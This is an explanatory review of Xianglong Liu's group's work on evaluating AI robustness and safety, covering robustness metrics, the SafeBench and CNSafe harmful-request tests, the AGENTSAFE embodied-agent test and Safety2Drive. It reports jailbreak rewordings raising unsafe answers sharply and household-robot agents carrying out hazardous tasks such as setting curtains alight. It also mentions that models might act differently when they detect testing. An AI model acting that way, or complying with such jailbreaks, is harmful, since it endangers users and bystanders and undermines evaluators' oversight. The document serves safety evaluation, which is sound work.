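Most papers on attacks and defences, including the one on ANP, rely mainly on the share of altered images that a model still classifies correctly. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) argued that this measure is not enough to explain why a defence works or fails. They assembled 23 measures of robustness and an open platform to run them. Xianglong Liu and Aishan Liu were the corresponding authors, and the journal *Pattern Recognition* published the final version in 2023.

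### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy under attack depends on the limit set for the attacker. In the framework's tests on CIFAR-10, an undefended classifier got 51.5% of images right when the limit applied to the sum of all changes to an image, but none when it applied to the largest single change. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, whether the model gives the wrong class a probability of 99% or one only slightly higher than the right class.

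Some of the 23 measures therefore concern the test images. One divides the range of values that each neuron produced in training into 100 sections and counts how many sections the test images reach. On an undefended ImageNet model, images from a simple one-step attack reached 56.7% of the sections and images from PGD reached 86.6%, so a test with only the simple attack would leave much of the network unexamined. Other measures cover the model's behaviour, such as its confidence in wrong answers, its errors on blurred or snowy images and the accuracy lost when a defence is added. The rest measure how far the outputs of the model's neurons shift under attack or how close images are to the point where the model's answer changes.

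Empirical boundary distance (EBD), which Liu's group had already used in the ANP paper, measures that closeness:

1. The program picks a set V of random directions, all at right angles to one another.
2. From image i, it moves along each direction until the model changes its answer, and records the distance.
3. It keeps the shortest of these distances, d_i, and averages over n images:

   EBD = (d₁ + … + d_n) / n

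A larger value is supposed to mean a stronger model. The three-number image from the earlier example scored 0.3 on 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.4. If the test searches only along the three axes, the answer flips when x₁ falls by 0.15, x₂ rises by 0.1 or x₃ falls by 0.3, so d is 0.1. This is too large, because the nearest flip is 0.08 away, on a diagonal the test didn't try. The error grows quickly with the number of inputs. Standard ImageNet pictures contain 150,528 numbers each, and for a linear classifier of these pictures, the boundary is typically several hundred times farther away in a random direction than in the direction where it is closest.

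The table compares EBD with percentage accuracy under AutoAttack. EBD-2 is a variant that uses an attack instead of random directions and counts the steps the attack needs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | EBD | EBD-2 | ImageNet accuracy | EBD | EBD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 34.5 | 9.3 | 46.9 | 0.2 | 18.1 | 3.9 |
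| TRADES | 35.5 | 9.0 | 46.4 | 0.1 | 26.1 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 37.7 | 9.1 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 45.2 | 3.0 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.3 | 10.0 | 61.0 | – | – | – |

In these figures, adversarial weight perturbation had both the highest accuracy under attack and the largest EBD on CIFAR-10, so EBD added little. This doesn't support Guo and colleagues' argument for EBD, which cited TRADES as having the highest accuracy under attack but not the largest EBD. On ImageNet, EBD was misleading because it ranked an undefended model that failed on every attacked image well above two defended ones. EBD-2 ranked the undefended model last on both datasets. Guo and colleagues recommend EBD for judging resistance to random noise, which is the use their results support.

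The framework measures a finished model. In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) instead studied which design and training choices make a model robust. They trained 49 standard networks on ImageNet with settings as equal as possible, sampled about 1,200 more from automatic design searches, and switched 11 training techniques on and off. They then tested the networks against nine attacks, natural disturbances, and "system noise", meaning small differences in how software decodes or resizes a picture.

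A network's design strongly affected its robustness. WideResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3, which have nearly the same size and ordinary accuracy, scored 36.6 and 23.7 for robustness to a weak PGD attack. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, were more robust to natural and system noise, while Transformers, which compare all parts of a picture with one another, were more robust to attacks. But the rankings could change with the type and strength of attack. The Transformer ViT beat the convolutional ResNet under AutoAttack but lost to it under a one-step attack. DeiT, another Transformer, beat the convolutional ResNeXt when each colour value could change by up to 0.5 out of 255, but lost to it when the limit was 2 out of 255.

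Using the same training settings for every design also suits some better than others. ViT-B/16 reached only 66.6% accuracy on unaltered images, against 76.3% for ResNet-50, so the study compares the designs under one training recipe, not at their best. Its advice to test with many kinds of noise still holds. A claim that one model is "more robust" than another means little unless the attack and the limit on its strength are stated.

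### Testing over a system's whole life

The group's prize-winning Chinese paper on life-cycle testing, 智能系统全生命周期安全测试理论与方法 ("Theory and Methods for Safety Testing of Intelligent Systems over Their Whole Life Cycle"), appeared in 2023 with Liu as corresponding author. Life-cycle testing checks a system at every stage, because faults can arise both before and after the model is finished. Someone may tamper with the training data, converting the model for a cheaper chip may change its answers, or its camera may later record weather that was missing from the training images. The group has worked on each of these problems separately, for example with RobustART's system noise and the RobustMQ tests of quantized models.

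### Harmful requests

By 2024 the group was also testing multimodal models, which answer in free text, so scoring them takes more than checking a label. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SafeBench*, used AI models to write the test as well as to mark it:

1. Ten language models listed the harms they considered most serious. The researchers combined the lists with developers' usage policies to get 23 categories.
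2. The models wrote 1,000 harmful requests per category. GPT-4o scored them for feasibility, harmfulness and fit with what a multimodal model can do, and the top 100 went into the test.
3. An image generator drew a picture for each request. Another model described the picture, and the generator tried again if the description didn't match.

The result was 2,300 text-image pairs, with spoken versions. Five small open language models served as a jury, each with a persona such as a wise elder. Each juror judged an answer safe or unsafe, scored its danger from 0 to 5, read the other jurors' reasons and could then revise its judgment. A majority vote decided the final verdict. The averaged scores gave a Safety Risk Index from 0 to 100. Despite the index's name, a higher score means safer.

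The team tested 15 open models and 6 commercial ones. These are some of the results:

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Safety Risk Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 1.2 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 96.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 10.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.4 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 55.1 | 58.0 |

Open models gave unsafe answers about 26 percentage points more often than commercial ones on average, though Microsoft's small open model Phi-3-Vision did better than GPT-4o. Newer models were not always safer, as the two generations of Qwen show. When the team compared several multimodal models with the language models inside them, the multimodal version gave more unsafe answers in all but one case. This suggests that training a model to handle images can weaken its earlier safety training.

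All of this depends on the jury. Five volunteers labelled answers to a subset of 500 requests, and the jury's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two sides agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If both sides call 30% of answers unsafe, p_e is 0.58, and a kappa of 0.89 means they agree on about 95% of answers. That is good for an automated judge, but too coarse to support strong conclusions from a gap of two or three points between the best models.

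Ying and colleagues also reported that discussion raised the jurors' average agreement with the final verdict from 0.37 to 0.61. This is weaker evidence, since jurors who copied the majority would produce the same rise. The overlap between examiners and candidates is a harder problem. All five jurors had helped write the requests, and GPT-4o both selected the requests and took the test. If these models all fail to recognise a kind of harm, it may be absent from the test and go unnoticed in the marking.

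### DeepSeek and a Chinese standard

In early 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek's models became widely known, the group tested their safety. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes CNSafe, a set of 3,100 test cases the group wrote in Chinese and English. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers, and people checked a sample.

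CNSafe follows TC260-003, a Chinese standard on the security of generative AI services. An answer is "unsafe" if it breaches the standard, which covers terrorism, discrimination and privacy, as well as content that goes against "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power. The percentage of unsafe answers therefore partly reflects compliance with China's content rules. The table gives this percentage for V3, a standard language model, and R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

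| Category | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 4.5 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 59.5 |
| Discrimination | 14.1 | 21.1 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4 | 11.2 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
| Infringement of rights | 6.1 | 9.4 | 19.7 | 66.1 |

The team left a fifth category, on services such as medical advice and industrial control, without a score because judging it takes expert knowledge.

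Ying and colleagues reported that requests in English succeeded 21.7 points more often on average than requests in Chinese. The gap was about 40 points for R1 and under 4 for V3. In their discussion, Ying and colleagues describe English as worse in every category, but V3 did slightly worse in Chinese on commercial misconduct.

They also concluded that R1's visible reasoning makes it less safe. R1 gave more unsafe answers than V3 in every row, but the two models also differ in their training. Scoring R1's final answers separately from its reasoning would have been a better test. On a second set of 1,000 requests, which the team had reworded to get around safety training, V3 was less safe than R1, giving unsafe answers 95% to 100% of the time in most categories, compared with typically 80% to 95% for R1.

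The team compared five other Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen-Max did best on CNSafe, with 3.6% unsafe answers, and the same company's reasoning model QwQ-32B did worst, with 26.6%. Alibaba's judge model therefore doesn't seem to have favoured all of the company's models.

Results for DeepSeek's multimodal model, VL2, revealed a flaw in the scoring. On requests with matching pictures, no more than about 6% of its answers in any category were rated unsafe. But many of its answers were strings of meaningless words, which the judge counted as safe. The researchers pointed this out themselves and attributed the good score to the model's poor understanding of images.

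They described their study as the first comprehensive safety evaluation of DeepSeek's models. A month earlier, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), by another team, had tested V3 and R1 in Chinese against the same standard, so the claim is true only if a comprehensive evaluation must include the image models. That team warned that the choice of test samples and scoring rules inevitably biases the results of such evaluations.

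### Robots and cars

An embodied agent may carry out a harmful request rather than just reply with text, as a chatbot does. In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested this using AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. They wrote 1,350 hazardous tasks for 45 scenes, such as setting fire to the curtains, and disguised each task in six ways to produce 8,100 instructions.

The tasks threaten a person, the surroundings or the robot itself. The authors based these three categories on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but the match is loose because Asimov's Second Law is about obeying orders, not damage to property.

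The test scores three stages separately. For perception, it checks how many of the relevant objects the agent recognised. For planning, GPT-4 judges whether the agent refused or produced a workable plan. For action, the simulator records whether the plan succeeded. If an agent receives 100 hazardous instructions, refuses 5, gives unclear replies to 15, plans 80 and completes 50 of those, its refusal rate is 5%, its planning rate 80% and its execution rate 50%. The 30 failed plans don't show that the agent is safe, because the simulator may not support the action. Another language model translates the agent's plans into simulator commands, so translation errors may cause some failures.

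Liu and colleagues ran AGENTSAFE on five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 2 Vision, and found that the agents often failed to refuse hazardous instructions. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), an outside review, even models that recognised objects well refused almost nothing. An earlier test, *SafeAgentBench* (2024), had a similar result. It used the same simulator with 750 tasks, and its most cautious agent refused only 10% of the openly hazardous ones, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports. Each test was presented as the first comprehensive one of its kind, but AGENTSAFE mainly added disguised instructions. The outside review's main criticism, which applies to both tests, is that household simulators represent only a narrow range of the places where robots will work.

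*Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), on which Liu was corresponding author, tests self-driving cars in the driving simulator CARLA. Its 70 test items come from official requirements such as the ISO 34504 standard and the European and Chinese car safety programmes. Testers can add bad weather, sensor faults or attacks to each item. An earlier driving test, *SafeBench* (2022), had eight scenarios with ten routes each. It is unrelated to the test of the same name from Liu's group.

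The table shows detection scores for a camera system, YOLOv5, and for PointPillars, which uses laser scans.

| Scenario | Condition | Camera | Laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Clear | 0.883 | 0.621 |
| Pedestrian steps out | Snow | 0.072 | 0.621 |
| Pedestrian steps out | Fog | 0.285 | 0.254 |
| Lane change | Clear | 0.882 | 0.452 |
| Lane change | Rain | 0.456 | 0.076 |

Simulated snow nearly blinded the camera system but did not affect the laser, while rain during a lane change hurt the laser more than the camera. A car that relied on either alone would be unsafe in some of these conditions. Some of the differences are probably due to chance or the simulation, because the laser score rose from 0.516 to 0.774 with an oncoming car in strong sunlight, and glare should not help a detector.

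By autumn 2025 the group had started testing agents that use websites. The dblp database lists SecureWebArena, a security test for such agents, and two more projects on testing self-driving systems, Bench2ADVLM and MetAdv.

### What a pass is worth

Fixed tests become less useful over time. Five of the six commercial models in SafeBench gave unsafe answers less than 3% of the time in 2024, which left little room to tell later models apart. The requests are also public, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not. The group responds that its pipeline can generate new requests automatically and that its collection can be used to build stronger attacks. Both would help, although new requests from the same ten models would probably resemble the old ones.

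Even if a model answers all 100 requests in a category safely, its true rate of unsafe answers to similar requests could be almost 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Ying and colleagues acknowledged that 100 requests per category may be too few. They also left out some extreme material, including requests about national leaders, for legal and ethical reasons, and did not test sound combined with images.

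Liu's group also studies jailbreaks, attempts to make a model give answers that its safety training should prevent. Qwen-VL-Chat gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of plain SafeBench requests, but to between 50% and 68% when the team applied three known attacks. DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe answers rose even more steeply when requests were reworded. Both models' fairly good results on plain requests were a poor guide to how they responded to jailbreaks.

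These tests also all work by giving the system a harmful request or a disturbed input and recording what it does. They were not designed to check whether a system would cause harm without being asked, or behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, so a system that passes might still do either.

### Public statements on AI risk

Liu's public position on AI risk and governance has to be inferred from papers he co-wrote, because he does not appear to have set out his own views in a talk, interview or signed statement. The DeepSeek study calls for "thorough pre-deployment testing of large models", and *AGENTSAFE* ends its summary with a similar call for rigorous evaluation.

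His links to standards are also indirect. Wei Bao and Jian Dong, who co-wrote the 2021 framework, worked at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body that helps write technical standards. CNSafe and Safety2Drive turn existing standards into tests. None of this shows that Liu has helped draft a standard or thinks governments should make such tests compulsory. It is also unclear from the papers whether he regards AI as a possible cause of catastrophe.
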